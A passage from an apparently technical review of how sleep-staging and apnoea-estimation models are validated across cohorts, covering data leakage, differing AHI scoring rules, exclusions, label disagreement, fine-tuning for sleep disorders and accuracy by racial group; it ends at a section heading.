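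For traits that vary between people in the same cohort, individual results solve this problem. MESA is the best of these cohorts for comparing racial groups, because it recorded four of them at home with one protocol and one type of sensor. But it ran at six centres, so a researcher should check whether an apparent racial gap comes from differences between centres that recruited different groups. Setting, sensor and scoring team barely vary within a cohort, so studying their effects requires pairs of cohorts that are alike in other ways. For example, MrOS and MESA both used the Nonin 8000 oximeter at home, so comparing men of the same age, race and AHI in the two studies would mostly show the effect of the study team and its scoring.

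For a model trained on SHHS, a researcher could sensibly start with MESA for the racial comparison, then repeat it in CFS, whose participants are younger and were recorded in a laboratory. A racial gap in performance that appears in both cohorts is harder to attribute to home recording or old age. MrOS would add very old men, and Valladolid would add severe disease and COPD. Because Valladolid differs from SHHS in both severity and lung disease, the researcher would need to evaluate the model separately on patients with and without COPD.

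The groups must also be large enough. If a model assigns 75% of people to the right severity class, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points for MESA's 743 white participants and ±5 points for its 250 Chinese American participants. The interval for the difference between the two groups is about ±6 points, so MESA can't reliably detect a smaller gap. Some comparisons use far fewer people. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob et al., 2026), a study of a sleep-staging model, used only nine insomnia patients and 16 healthy people from CAP. With nine patients, each one a classifier misses lowers its sensitivity by 11 points.

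### Keeping training data out of the test

If the same people or their close relatives appear in both the training and test data, a problem researchers call leakage, the test score will be too high.

SHHS recorded many participants twice. The public version contains 5,793 recordings from the first visit and 2,651 from the second, from only 5,797 people. If a team trains a model on 90% of the first recordings and tests it on all the second ones, about nine in ten test subjects will also be in the training data. If the model is 90% accurate for those subjects and 75% accurate for people not in the training data, its measured accuracy will be 88.5%.

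Levy and colleagues removed their training participants from the second visit, which left 621 recordings, far more than the roughly 330 expected. The tenth of participants they had held out, plus those whose first recording was unusable, come to about 720 people, and fewer than half of all participants have a second recording. Either the split differed from the one they describe or some training participants remained. In either case, the second visit is a repeat test within the training cohort, not external validation.

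Relatives cause a similar problem in CFS, whose public recordings come from 144 families with an average of about five members each. If a team randomly assigns 80% of these people to training, the chance that a test subject's four relatives in a family of five are all outside the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test subject would therefore have a relative in the training data, who may share inherited features of the airway, the heartbeat or the EEG.

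When CFS serves only as an external cohort, its families can't leak into training, but they still make the result less precise. If relatives' results resemble each other with a correlation $\rho$, and families have $m$ members, then $n$ people carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated people. With $m = 5$ and a correlation of 0.2, the 728 people in CFS count as about 400. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole families when calculating confidence intervals. Levy and colleagues resampled from the test set without mentioning families, so their intervals for CFS may be too narrow.

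A newer kind of leakage comes from pretraining. In a foundation model, a large network called the encoder first learns general patterns from unlabeled recordings, for instance by filling in hidden parts of the signal. The developers then usually freeze the encoder and train a small network on top of it, called a head, for a task such as sleep staging. A test cohort may therefore have shaped the model even if the developers never used its labels to train the head.

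Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, pretrained their encoder on 235,865 recordings from 24 cohorts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SemPSG*, used nine cohorts. Both teams kept their test participants out of pretraining. This prevents the encoder from memorising individuals, but it still gets to know the equipment and habits of every cohort it trains on. As a result, each of the popular public cohorts is external for some models and not for others:

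| Cohort | OxiNet | SemPSG encoder | SleepFM-2 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS | Training | Pretraining | Unseen |
| MESA | Unseen | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| CFS | Unseen | Unseen | Pretraining |
| MrOS | Unseen | Pretraining | Pretraining |

No cohort in the table is new to all three models, so a fair comparison would need another one. CFS is also a weak test for SleepFM-2 because it includes members of the same families. Thapa and colleagues split their data by participant and used 592 of the 730 CFS recordings for training. Unless they also grouped relatives, most of the 102 test recordings come from people with family members in the training set.

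An overlap can also be hard to spot from a dataset's name. Thapa and colleagues use "HSP" only for the Harvard part of the Human Sleep Project, which they kept out of pretraining. But the project's public release also contains the Stanford recordings they trained on, and it identifies hospitals only by code. Eighty percent of their pretraining recordings belong to the company BioSerenity and are not public, so outsiders can't check them for patients who also appear in a test cohort.

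### Making the labels comparable

SHHS technicians staged sleep under older rules that divided deep sleep into stages 3 and 4, according to how much of the epoch slow waves filled. The current rules have a single stage, N3. *Characterizing sleep spindles in 11,630 individuals from the National Sleep Research Resource* combined six studies and merged the two old stages into N3 for SHHS, as is usual. Some differences remain after merging, because the current rules also call for electrodes at the front of the head, where slow waves are largest. A technician who follows them may find more deep sleep in the same person than one who follows the older rules.

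Merging stages can also make the task easier. Suppose a model mislabels 180 of 1,000 epochs, giving an accuracy of 82%, and 50 of these errors are confusions between N1 and N2. If a researcher merges N1 and N2 into "light sleep", those 50 errors disappear and accuracy rises to 87%. Scores from two cohorts are therefore comparable only if both use the same set of stages.

For models that estimate the AHI, the main problem is the definition of a hypopnoea. Take a person who sleeps for six hours and has 24 apnoeas and 84 partial reductions in airflow. Of these reductions, 24 come with an oxygen drop of at least 4%, and 18 with a drop of at least 3% but below 4%. Another 30 have a smaller drop but end in an arousal, and the last 12 have neither. The AHI for this one night could be any of the following:

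| Hypopnoeas counted | Apnoeas and hypopnoeas | AHI | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen drop of at least 4% | 48 | 8 | Mild |
| Oxygen drop of at least 3% | 66 | 11 | Mild |
| Oxygen drop of at least 3%, or an arousal | 96 | 16 | Moderate |
| Every partial reduction | 108 | 18 | Moderate |

An oximetry model that estimates an AHI of 9 for this person is nearly right under the first definition but gets the severity wrong under the third. If a team trains the model on labels from one of these definitions and tests it on labels from the other, the change in definition will look like a failure on the new population.

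*Calibration Model for Apnea-Hypopnea Indices* calculated AHIs under three definitions for SHHS participants and developed a model to convert between them. The conversion is useful when a cohort provides only one AHI, but it holds only on average. For example, a person with an AHI of 8 under the 4% rule might have no arousals, and would still have an AHI near 8 under the broader rule.

Recounting the events is better, and the NSRR cohorts make this possible. As Levy and colleagues describe, technicians first marked events by the fall in airflow alone. Software then attached to each event the size of the oxygen drop and any arousal, so the archive could calculate several AHIs from one round of scoring. Levy and colleagues chose NSRR's *ahi_a0h3a*, which counts all apnoeas, plus hypopnoeas with a 3% oxygen drop or an arousal. A stricter variable, *ahi_a0h4*, requires a 4% drop for hypopnoeas.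 In Valladolid, technicians applied the 3%-or-arousal rule directly.

Variables with the same name may not measure the same thing. On the archive's forum, a user named Joachim pointed out that the original SHHS scoring guidelines set a 2% oxygen threshold for hypopnoeas, which conflicts with the account in Levy and colleagues. The staff member who replied knew of no project that had rescored the recordings under the newer rule. If technicians did skip events with an oxygen drop below 2%, the archive can't count those that ended only in an arousal, and its AHIs for SHHS are too low. In another exchange, a staff member named Mike corrected the formula for *ahi_a0h3a* and promised to fix it in a later release. A study should therefore name both the variable and the release it used.

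The type of recording matters too, as NSRR notes in its guide to combining datasets. Simple home tests don't record the EEG, so they can't detect arousals and have to divide by recording time instead of sleep time. If the person in the table spent eight hours in bed, a home test would give an AHI of 12 instead of 16, even if it found all 96 events of the third definition.

### Whom the exclusions remove

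Levy and colleagues left out faulty recordings, people under 18 and nights with less than four hours of sleep. These rules removed 3% of the recordings from the first SHHS visit and from MESA, 5% from MrOS and 20% from CFS. In CFS, 58 of the 142 excluded people were under 18, 13 had faulty recordings and 71 had slept too little. Leaving out children is reasonable because doctors use different AHI cut-offs for them. Leaving out short nights is harder to justify, because people may sleep badly due to insomnia, pain, severe apnoea or the sensors themselves, and all of these will occur in clinical use.

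Such exclusions could change a model's measured accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate for the 586 people who remain in CFS but only 60% accurate for the 71 short sleepers, its accuracy for all 657 is 77.8%. If its accuracy for the short sleepers is unknown, the overall figure could be between 71% and 82%. For MESA, where only 54 of 2,056 people slept too little, the range is less than three percentage points wide. If exclusions are more common in one racial group than in another, they can also create or hide a gap in accuracy between them, so a study that compares groups should report the exclusions for each.

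Some evidence suggests that short sleepers are harder to classify. Levy and colleagues excluded people who slept for less than four hours, but they measured sleep from when a person first fell into sustained sleep to when they last woke, and counted any waking in between as sleep. Some people who actually slept for less than four hours therefore stayed in the test. OxiNet classified 15 people with severe apnoea as having mild apnoea or none, and all of them had slept for less than four hours, 3.4 on average. The missing sleep time probably explains these errors. A person with 100 events in 3.3 hours of sleep has an AHI of 30, which is severe, but the same events spread over a seven-hour night suggest an AHI of 14, which is mild. Applying the four-hour rule to actual sleep would have removed these errors from the results and made OxiNet look more accurate, although the model would have been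 the same.

Requiring complete data can remove many more people. When Thapa and colleagues compared the value of different sensors, they kept only people with every signal type, which reduced the Stanford test group from 4,658 people to 2,798. Other exclusions happen before the data reach an archive. DOD-O, a public cohort of 55 Californian patients with suspected breathing disorders, excluded anyone with morbid obesity, anyone who took sleep medication and people with certain heart, lung or neurological diseases. A good score on DOD-O is therefore little evidence of how well a model works for such patients, who are common in sleep clinics.

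### How independent is the test?

A cohort can be new to one part of a model and familiar to another, as in SleepFM-2. Its encoder was trained without two of the study's 26 PSG cohorts, SHHS and the Harvard recordings. Thapa and colleagues used the Harvard cohort for their most ambitious test, in which the model uses one night of sleep and a person's age, sex and body mass index to predict which of 939 conditions that person will develop within six years.

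The measure of success was the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the one who falls ill sooner has the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. SleepFM-2 averaged 0.721 at Stanford, whose recordings were used in its pretraining, and 0.706 at Harvard. Age, sex and body mass index alone gave 0.683 at Stanford and 0.665 at Harvard. The previous version of SleepFM reached 0.709 and 0.676, so the new encoder improved the score more at Harvard, whose recordings it had not been trained on.

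Thapa and colleagues trained a separate head in each system. The Harvard head had up to 10,285 local recordings with known outcomes, from which it could learn how often each disease occurs there and how local doctors record diagnoses. The result is good evidence that the encoder extracts information that is useful in a new place. It doesn't show that Harvard could have used Stanford's disease predictor unchanged, which Thapa and colleagues clearly say they did not try. The Harvard result is therefore an internal test of the complete predictor.

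The missing experiment, testing the Stanford head on Harvard's patients, would take little work because both heads already exist. If the Stanford head scored almost as well there as Harvard's own head, a small hospital without thousands of labelled recordings might be able to use it. If it scored much worse, the hospital would need to collect data and train its own. Both systems' patients were referred by a doctor for a sleep study, so even a good result would not show how well the predictor works in the general population. Thapa and colleagues also did not comprehensively compare performance across demographic groups.

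The sleep-staging scores on SHHS also need careful interpretation, because the encoder was not trained on this cohort but the training data for staging included 3,293 SHHS recordings. Macro-F1 was 0.803 on SHHS and 0.772 on the Harvard recordings, within the range of 0.716 to 0.818 on the five cohorts used to train the encoder. Training the encoder on a cohort's unlabelled signals therefore seems to matter little if labels from that cohort are available to train the head.

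A smaller test on the Dreem recordings, which neither the encoder nor the head had used, is the closest thing to external validation in the study. Five experts had marked breathing events in these recordings. Thapa and colleagues compared each expert with the consensus of the other four and found an average F1 of 0.404. SleepFM-2 scored 0.462 against the same consensuses, significantly better than three of the experts and worse than one.

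Grieger and colleagues trained and validated AnySleep on 13 datasets and kept another 15 for testing, eight of them for ordinary 30-second sleep staging. The network does not need a new head for each dataset, so these eight are external tests of the finished model. AnySleep also accepts any combination of EEG and EOG channels, so researchers don't have to exclude recordings that lack a particular electrode. Two of the 15 test datasets are parts of the same Montreal archive, so they are somewhat less varied than their number suggests.

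| Test | Had the network seen other recordings from the cohort? | Had it learned from the cohort's labels? |
|---|---|---|
| SleepFM-2, staging in MESA | Yes | Yes |
| SleepFM-2, disease prediction at Harvard | No | Yes |
| SleepFM-2, breathing events in the Dreem recordings | No | No |
| AnySleep, staging in eight held-out datasets | No | No |

SleepFM-2's pretraining data includes five cohorts that Grieger and colleagues held out from AnySleep's training, four of them small and one from Stanford. Testing on any of these cohorts would be external validation for AnySleep but not for SleepFM-2.

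Data that are independent of one model in a study may not be independent of another. Grieger and colleagues used the output of AnySleep, a sleep-staging network, on held-out datasets to tell patients from healthy people. They counted how often each pattern of two successive stage changes, such as N2 to wake and back to N2, occurred in a night, then trained a second model, a classifier, on these counts. For sleep apnoea, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 with 55 patients from DOD-O and 25 healthy people from DOD-H. All the patients slept at a clinic in California and all the healthy volunteers at a military research institute in France, so the classifier may have partly learned to distinguish the two sites.

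## Results on people with sleep apnoea and other sleep disorders

Most sleep-staging models are less accurate for people with sleep disorders than for healthy sleepers. Some of this drop in accuracy comes from the model and some from the reference labels, because technicians also disagree more when scoring disordered sleep.

### Why disorders make staging harder

Obstructive sleep apnoea breaks up sleep because many breathing events end in an arousal, a brief burst of waking brain activity during which the airway reopens. At an AHI of 60, an event occurs about once a minute, or once every two epochs. Many epochs then contain both sleep and an arousal, but each gets only one label.

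Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, measured how arousals affect U-Sleep, the EEG-based network of Perslev and colleagues. Technicians had marked more than 46,000 arousals in 339 recordings. The network assigned a lower probability to its predicted stage in epochs with an arousal than in epochs without one. This held for every sleep stage, whether or not a breathing event had caused the arousal.

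Models that use the heartbeat or the pulse wave infer sleep stage from changes in heart rate and blood flow, which apnoea also disturbs. The heart typically slows while the airway is blocked and speeds up when breathing resumes. The small arteries in the finger also narrow, which shrinks the pulse wave. Attia, Shani Hershkovich and colleagues (2024), in *SleepPPG-Net2*, suggest that these disturbances explain their pulse-wave model's errors in apnoea patients, though they did not test this directly.

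Other disorders change how sleep stages look in a recording. The chin muscles normally relax in REM sleep, but in REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) they stay active, and the sleeper may shout, kick and act out dreams. RBD is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease, which can slow the waking brain rhythm, remove many of the spindles that mark N2 and make the eye movements of REM sleep rarer. The recording may then contain few of the features that a model trained on other people uses to distinguish the stages.

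*Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* (van der Aar, van Gilst and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effects of broken sleep from those of altered sleep stages. The researchers matched 36 people with RBD to 36 people with mild or moderate apnoea by age and sex, and ran two models on both groups. A model that used EEG, eye and chin signals reached a kappa of 0.74 in the RBD group and 0.80 in the apnoea group. A model that used pulse and movement from a wrist device reached 0.50 and 0.63.

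The RBD group had the lower scores even though its median AHI was about half the other group's (10 against 19). According to the technicians' labels, uninterrupted stretches of each stage lasted about as long in both groups, so broken sleep is probably not the main reason for the difference. Both models often labelled REM sleep as light sleep. The EEG-based model made this error more often in patients whose chin muscles relaxed less. The wrist model, which has no chin signal, showed no such link, and van der Aar and colleagues suggest that early damage to the nerves controlling the heart may have made REM harder for it to recognise. The wrist model's training data included recordings from the same Dutch database, so both of its scores might be lower in a new clinic.

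### A pulse-wave model and six cohorts

SleepPPG-Net2 classifies each epoch as wake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM from PPG alone. Its predecessor, SleepPPG-Net, was trained first on ECG recordings from SHHS and then on PPG recordings from MESA, and was less accurate on other cohorts. For the new version, Attia and colleagues added four of five smaller cohorts to the training data and tested the model on the fifth, repeating this until each of the five had been the test cohort once. They report a total of 2,574 people across MESA and the five smaller cohorts.

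| Cohort | People | Who they were | Median kappa, trained on MESA | Median kappa, trained on several cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA (internal test) | 2,054 | Older Americans | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CFS | 259 | Adults from Cleveland families | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| ABC | 49 | People with severe apnoea and obesity | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| HomePAP | 118 | People likely to have moderate or severe apnoea | 0.63 | 0.69 |
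| SLEEPAI | 38 | Israeli patients with and without apnoea | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CAP | 63 | People with various sleep disorders | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The MESA scores come from the 10% of its members held out from training. On the left-out cohorts, the gain ranged from 3% to 19% and was largest in CAP, where the old model had done worst. The paper gives this range as 1% to 19%, but the 1% is the gain on the MESA internal test.

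When CAP was the test cohort, the other four small cohorts added only 464 people to the roughly 1,850 from MESA, which suggests that the variety of the training data mattered more than its size. But the new network also has an extra layer that randomly alters the statistics of its internal features during training, to imitate differences between cohorts. Attia and colleagues tested the extra cohorts and the extra layer only together, so the gain can't be credited to the cohorts alone.

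They also analysed which people in the four American cohorts had low kappas. Kappa fell with age (a standardised coefficient of −0.216) and with AHI (−0.175), and was lower in men than in women (−0.205), while ethnicity had no significant effect. A standardised coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The middle half of the MESA test group had kappas between 0.67 and 0.81, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.10. A rise of one standard deviation in age or AHI therefore lowers kappa by only roughly 0.02.

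Effects of this size can't explain why the model scored 0.18 lower on CAP than on MESA. CAP included 16 people with RBD, and the model labelled 44% of their REM sleep as wake, compared with less than 3% in the other cohorts. Van der Aar and colleagues found a different error, in which models mistook REM for light sleep. With 16 patients in one study and 36 in the other, the difference could come from the patients or from the models.

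In CAP, the model also had unusual difficulty telling light sleep from deep sleep, a problem unrelated to REM sleep and therefore to RBD. Combining light and deep sleep into one class raises the median kappa from 0.57 to 0.72 in CAP, but only from 0.75 to 0.83 in MESA. The CAP technicians used older scoring rules, so some of these apparent errors may reflect a different definition of deep sleep.

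For some purposes, total sleep time matters more than sleep stages. Levy and colleagues suggested that PPG could supply the sleep time an oximetry model needs to calculate the AHI. SleepPPG-Net2's estimate was off by 24 minutes on average. For someone who sleeps six hours, that error would change the AHI by 6% or 7%, which would move only people already near a cut-off across it.

The test cohorts included few people with an irregular heartbeat or central apnoea, and almost all the recordings came from one manufacturer's fingertip oximeters. These gaps matter because the model relies on the pulse.

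### EEG models and the Bern registry

EEG-based models have had much larger tests. SOMNUS, the ensemble that Dei Rossi and colleagues built in *SLEEPYLAND*, had an average macro-F1 of 0.775 on held-out people from its 17 training datasets and 0.762 on seven datasets from other sources. This gap is small compared with the differences between datasets, where scores ranged from 0.687 to 0.872 on the internal tests and from 0.694 to 0.836 on the external ones.

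The ensemble scored lowest in an internal test on a Stanford dataset that includes patients with narcolepsy, a disorder of excessive sleepiness in which REM sleep can begin abnormally early. It scored highest on a cohort with an average age of 18. The type of sleeper therefore affected its score more than whether it had trained on the dataset.

Training on one cohort does not give this stability. The network mentioned earlier, which failed outside its training cohort, was trained only on EEG recordings from SHHS. SHHS is the largest of the datasets, with 8,444 recordings, but that many nights did not make up for the lack of variety.

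In another comparison, Dei Rossi and colleagues trained a version of the ensemble without six of the data sources, which held about a third of the recordings. The full version did better on five of the seven external datasets, but slightly worse on the datasets that both versions had trained on. The full version also had more recordings to train on, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

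The Bern registry, one of the seven external datasets, is large and varied enough to show how accuracy depends on a patient's traits. Dei Rossi and colleagues fitted a regression to 6,633 of its recordings, with age, sex, AHI and the number of periodic leg movements per hour as predictors. For a 50-year-old woman without leg movements, the expected macro-F1, $m$, of the ensemble follows

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = 1.12 - 0.05 \times \frac{\text{AHI}}{10}$$

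At an AHI of 0, the right-hand side is 1.12, so $m = 1/(1+e^{-1.12})$, or about 0.754. At an AHI of 30, the threshold for severe apnoea, the right-hand side is 0.97 and $m$ is about 0.725, a drop of about 0.03. For a man of the same age, the right-hand side is 0.06 lower, so $m$ is about 0.743 without apnoea and 0.713 at an AHI of 30.

Over the same range of AHI, the expected F1 for the woman falls from 0.84 to 0.80 for stage N2, but only from 0.74 to 0.72 for stage N3. Scores are lower for children and old people than for people of ages in between.

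The regression also estimates the error in minutes for each sleep stage. For the 50-year-old woman without apnoea, the ensemble underestimates N1 by 28 minutes and overestimates N2 by 37. At an AHI of 30, these errors grow to about 45 and 48 minutes. The two errors largely cancel out, so the ensemble overestimates total light sleep by about 9 minutes without apnoea and 2 minutes at an AHI of 30. It underestimates deep sleep by more than 20 minutes in both cases. The paper's text describes N1 as overestimated, but the table gives a negative error, and the errors for the four sleep stages add up to the error in total sleep time only if the N1 error is negative.

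The model underestimates total sleep time by about 9 minutes in people without apnoea and 15 minutes in people with an AHI of 30. For a woman with an AHI of 30 who slept for seven hours, the shorter sleep time would raise her estimated AHI to about 31.

A measurable loss of staging accuracy may make little difference to a diagnosis. *Beyond accuracy* (2025), which introduced this regression method, found that errors in both U-Sleep and another staging program, YASA, varied with age. Measures calculated from the programs' output were still non-inferior for assessing the risk of sleep apnoea, meaning that any loss of performance stayed within a set margin.

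Macro-F1 fell as apnoea became more severe, and the effect was almost the same for every network. The AHI coefficient was −0.05 for each of the three network designs and for the full ensemble. Since the designs are very different, the fall probably comes from the recordings, the training data or the labels.

### Model errors and doubtful labels

To measure how much of a model's apparent error comes from the labels, researchers need several technicians to score the same nights. Five experts labelled each of the two Dreem cohorts, DOD-H (25 healthy sleepers) and DOD-O (55 apnoea patients). Dei Rossi and colleagues compared each expert with the consensus of the other four, and compared SOMNUS with the consensus of the four most reliable experts.

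| | Healthy sleepers | Apnoea patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert, macro-F1 | 0.786 | 0.727 | −0.059 |
| SOMNUS, macro-F1 | 0.852 | 0.802 | −0.050 |
| Average expert, kappa | 0.799 | 0.765 | −0.034 |
| SOMNUS, kappa | 0.889 | 0.854 | −0.035 |

On these recordings, the experts' agreement fell by about as much as the ensemble's, so the ensemble's lower scores alone don't show that it had learned too little about apnoea.

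Most of the fall in macro-F1 came from deep sleep (N3). The experts' F1 for N3 dropped from 0.785 to 0.569, and the ensemble's from 0.841 to 0.685. Because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of five stages, N3 accounts for 0.043 of the experts' loss of 0.059 and 0.031 of the ensemble's loss of 0.050. Some of the drop arises because N3 was rarer in the apnoea cohort, at 10% of epochs compared with about 14% in the healthy cohort. If a patient has only a few minutes of deep sleep, a handful of disputed epochs can push that night's F1 for N3 close to zero.

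Similar falls don't prove that the labels caused all of the ensemble's additional errors. The two cohorts also differ in site and equipment, which may have affected the experts and the network in different ways. The consensus may be less reliable for apnoea patients, in which case some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the reference labels.

Apnoea doesn't lower every model's score. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024) tested the aSAGA network on the same two cohorts without retraining it. Accuracy was 80% and kappa 0.71 for the healthy sleepers, compared with 82% and 0.74 for the apnoea patients. The patients' scores were also slightly higher for each of the five sleep stages.

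The most likely explanation is the training data. aSAGA was trained on 710 patients with suspected apnoea at a hospital in Brisbane, so the healthy volunteers were less like its training population than the Dreem patients were. On 88 held-out Brisbane patients, the network reached a kappa of 0.74 using a single channel, the same as for the Dreem patients.

Rusanen and colleagues pooled all epochs, whereas the SOMNUS scores in the table are averages over nights. This difference does not explain the contrast between the results, because SOMNUS's pooled macro-F1 also fell, from 0.86 to 0.82. The contrast may be due to chance. If accuracy varies between sleepers with a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between groups of this size has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a two-point advantage for the patients could easily be luck. The result is better evidence that aSAGA did not get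 worse with apnoea than that it improved.

Strøm and colleagues had a second technician rescore 21 recordings on which a model and the first technician had agreed poorly (kappa below 0.6), along with ten recordings with a kappa above 0.6. The second technician saw neither the first technician's labels nor the model's.

| Kappa between | 21 hard recordings | 10 easier recordings |
|---|---|---|
| First technician and model | 0.52 | 0.75 |
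| First and second technicians | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Second technician and model | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Model and both technicians, where they agreed | 0.69 | 0.84 |

On the hard recordings, the two technicians agreed with each other no better than either did with the model. Counting only the epochs on which the technicians agreed shrinks the gap between hard and easier recordings from 0.23 to 0.15, so doubtful labels account for roughly a third of it. The rest is more likely to be the model's own error, because the remaining labels are fairly secure. This split is approximate, because Strøm and colleagues chose the hard recordings because the model agreed poorly with the first technician on them, which exaggerates the original gap.

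A model's uncertainty can help locate doubtful labels. Rusanen and colleagues ranked the epochs from the Dreem apnoea patients by how uncertain aSAGA's staging was. The most uncertain 40% contained more than 80% of aSAGA's disagreements with the experts. The researchers also tested aSAGA on 50 home recordings that ten technicians had scored. It marked a median of 10.3% of each night as uncertain, whereas the technicians disagreed strongly on only 2.4%. The epochs it marked included more than half of those with strong disagreement.

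On these home recordings, individual technicians matched the majority label for 69% to 91% of epochs, and aSAGA matched it for 83%. If the model were scored against a single technician's labels, its measured accuracy could be much higher or lower depending on which of the ten was chosen.

### Fine-tuning for particular patients

If a model's training data included too few people with a disorder, a developer can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of patients with that disorder. Strøm and colleagues trained a copy of U-Sleep on 19,236 recordings from people without neurodegenerative disease. Its average kappa per night was 0.82 on held-out recordings from those datasets, but 0.66 in two research cohorts of people with Parkinson's disease, people with RBD and controls.

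Fine-tuning on these two cohorts raised kappa to 0.74 in members held out from training. At a Danish sleep clinic that had contributed no training data, kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.64, about half the gain in the held-out members. Further training on the clinic's own recordings brought no significant improvement, so the remaining errors were not simply due to unfamiliar local equipment or habits.

In the research cohorts, the fine-tuned model's kappa did not differ significantly between the patient groups and the controls. At the Danish clinic, however, its median kappa was 0.75 for controls, 0.65 for people with RBD alone and 0.59 for people with Parkinson's disease but no RBD.

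The choice of controls probably explains part of this. In the research cohorts, many controls had joined through RBD screening because they reported disturbed sleep, and they tended to have a higher AHI than the patients. The Danish controls were younger than the patients and had a lower AHI. A model can appear equally accurate for patients and controls either because it stages the patients well or because the controls are also hard to stage.

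The evidence on narcolepsy is more limited. Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine‐tuning* that fine-tuning raised kappa from 0.72 to 0.75 in 23 patients with narcolepsy or borderline narcolepsy. The original network had trained on only 154 people, and the fine-tuning added 76, including seven with definite narcolepsy and 23 borderline cases. The improvement may therefore come from training on more people rather than from including people with narcolepsy.

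In *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography*, Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026) trained a general network on the 100 Duke patients in DREAMT, using cross-validation that held out each patient once for testing. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each group of patients, defined by sex, age, AHI or a pair of these traits.

The general network had a kappa of 0.589. The copy fine-tuned for men reached 0.680 and the one for women 0.629, while the copies for the four AHI classes ranged from 0.607 in severe apnoea to 0.686 in people without apnoea. According to the abstract, 35 of 37 fine-tuned models beat the general one, but the tables list 35 models, and 31 of them beat it.

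These comparisons are hard to interpret because Hossain and Kshirsagar scored the general network on all 100 patients and each copy only on its own group. The high kappa in people without apnoea may just mean that they are easier to stage. To remove this effect of case mix, one can average the copies' accuracy over the whole cohort, weighting each group by its number of people:

| How the patients were divided | Number of groups | Average accuracy |
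|---|---|---|
| Not divided (general network) | 1 | 70.5% |
| By sex | 2 | 75.2% |
| By age | 3 | 74.5% |
| By AHI | 4 | 75.0% |
| By sex and AHI | 8 | 74.1% |
| By age and AHI | 12 | 73.1% |

Accuracy still rises by several points, so case mix can't explain the whole gain. But the rise is almost the same whether patients are grouped by sex, age or AHI class, and the finer divisions do slightly worse. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra round of training rather than from matching the model to the patient. Fine-tuning on random groups of the same sizes would test this, but the study didn't include that control.

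The smallest groups had only five people. In each of the three rounds of testing, the copy for such a group trained on three or four patients and was tested on the other one or two. Three of the four copies that scored below the general network were for groups with severe apnoea. A copy could also have a good kappa but fail badly on one sleep stage. The copy for people over 65 with moderate apnoea had a kappa of 0.612, but its F1 for deep sleep was 0.028, which means that it missed or mislabelled nearly all deep sleep.

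The results for the smaller groups may also be affected by leakage, meaning that some people were used in both training and testing. Hossain and Kshirsagar trained five versions of the general network, each without a different set of 20 patients. They write that they always tested a copy on people who were not used to train its starting version. If so, the people in each round of testing must all come from one set of 20, and three rounds can cover at most three of the five sets. A group of 16 people will almost certainly have members in more than three sets, so either the study left some of them out of the tests or some had already appeared in training.

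The study is also an internal test. All 100 patients came from one sleep laboratory, so the results can't show whether a model fine-tuned for Duke's male patients would work well for men elsewhere.

### Recognising the disorder itself

The changes that make disordered sleep hard to stage may also help a model to recognise the disorder. Dei Rossi, Fiorillo and colleagues (2026), in *On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations*, tested this on 7,906 recordings from the Bern registry. They took five large networks, none of them trained on Bern data, and left them unchanged. Two had learned to stage sleep from technicians' labels, and three were foundation models trained on unlabelled recordings. The researchers then trained a second network on each model's internal output to identify six groups of disorders.

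The table gives the results for SleepTransformer, the best of the five on average, and for a simpler model that used only age, sex and body measurements. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Disorder group | Share of recordings | Age, sex and body measurements | SleepTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-disordered breathing | 70.3% | 0.767 | 0.874 |
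| Insomnia | 14.3% | 0.641 | 0.738 |
| Hypersomnolence, including narcolepsy | 10.1% | 0.721 | 0.787 |
| Movement disorders | 8.3% | 0.564 | 0.644 |
| Parasomnias, including RBD | 5.1% | 0.618 | 0.803 |
| Circadian rhythm disorders | 1.2% | 0.521 | 0.616 |

The recordings added most for parasomnias. A model that used only summaries of the technicians' stages, such as the percentage of REM sleep, scored 0.524 for this group, barely better than guessing, so the useful information was in the signals rather than the stage labels. This fits van der Aar and colleagues' suggestion that a model's difficulty with REM sleep could itself be a sign of RBD.

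Training on more cohorts helped here too, but less than adding sensors. A version of SleepTransformer trained on the EEG of a single cohort scored an average of 0.704 across the six groups. Training on the EEG of many cohorts raised this to 0.716. Adding the eye, muscle and heart signals raised it to 0.724, and adding breathing effort raised it to 0.743. For sleep-disordered breathing alone, the breathing signals raised the score from 0.826 to 0.874.

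The single-cohort version did not fail in Bern the way the staging network trained only on SHHS had failed elsewhere. One probable reason is that the second network had trained on thousands of Bern recordings with known diagnoses, so it could adapt to that version. Cross-validation never split a patient's recordings between the training and test data, but the complete system had still learned from Bern's patients, equipment and diagnostic habits. The study therefore tests the five original networks externally but the disorder classifier only internally.

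## An oxygen-signal model tested across racial groups

OxiNet, the network that estimates the AHI from blood oxygen, is the fullest example of a sleep model tested across racial groups. Levy and colleagues trained it on SHHS, whose participants were mostly white, and reported its accuracy by race label in two other cohorts. In both, it was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. Skin pigment could explain this because it can interfere with an oximeter, but the published scores don't show whether it does. They may also understate the problem, because the oximeter that supplies the model's input also helps determine the reference AHI.

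### From oxygen readings to an AHI

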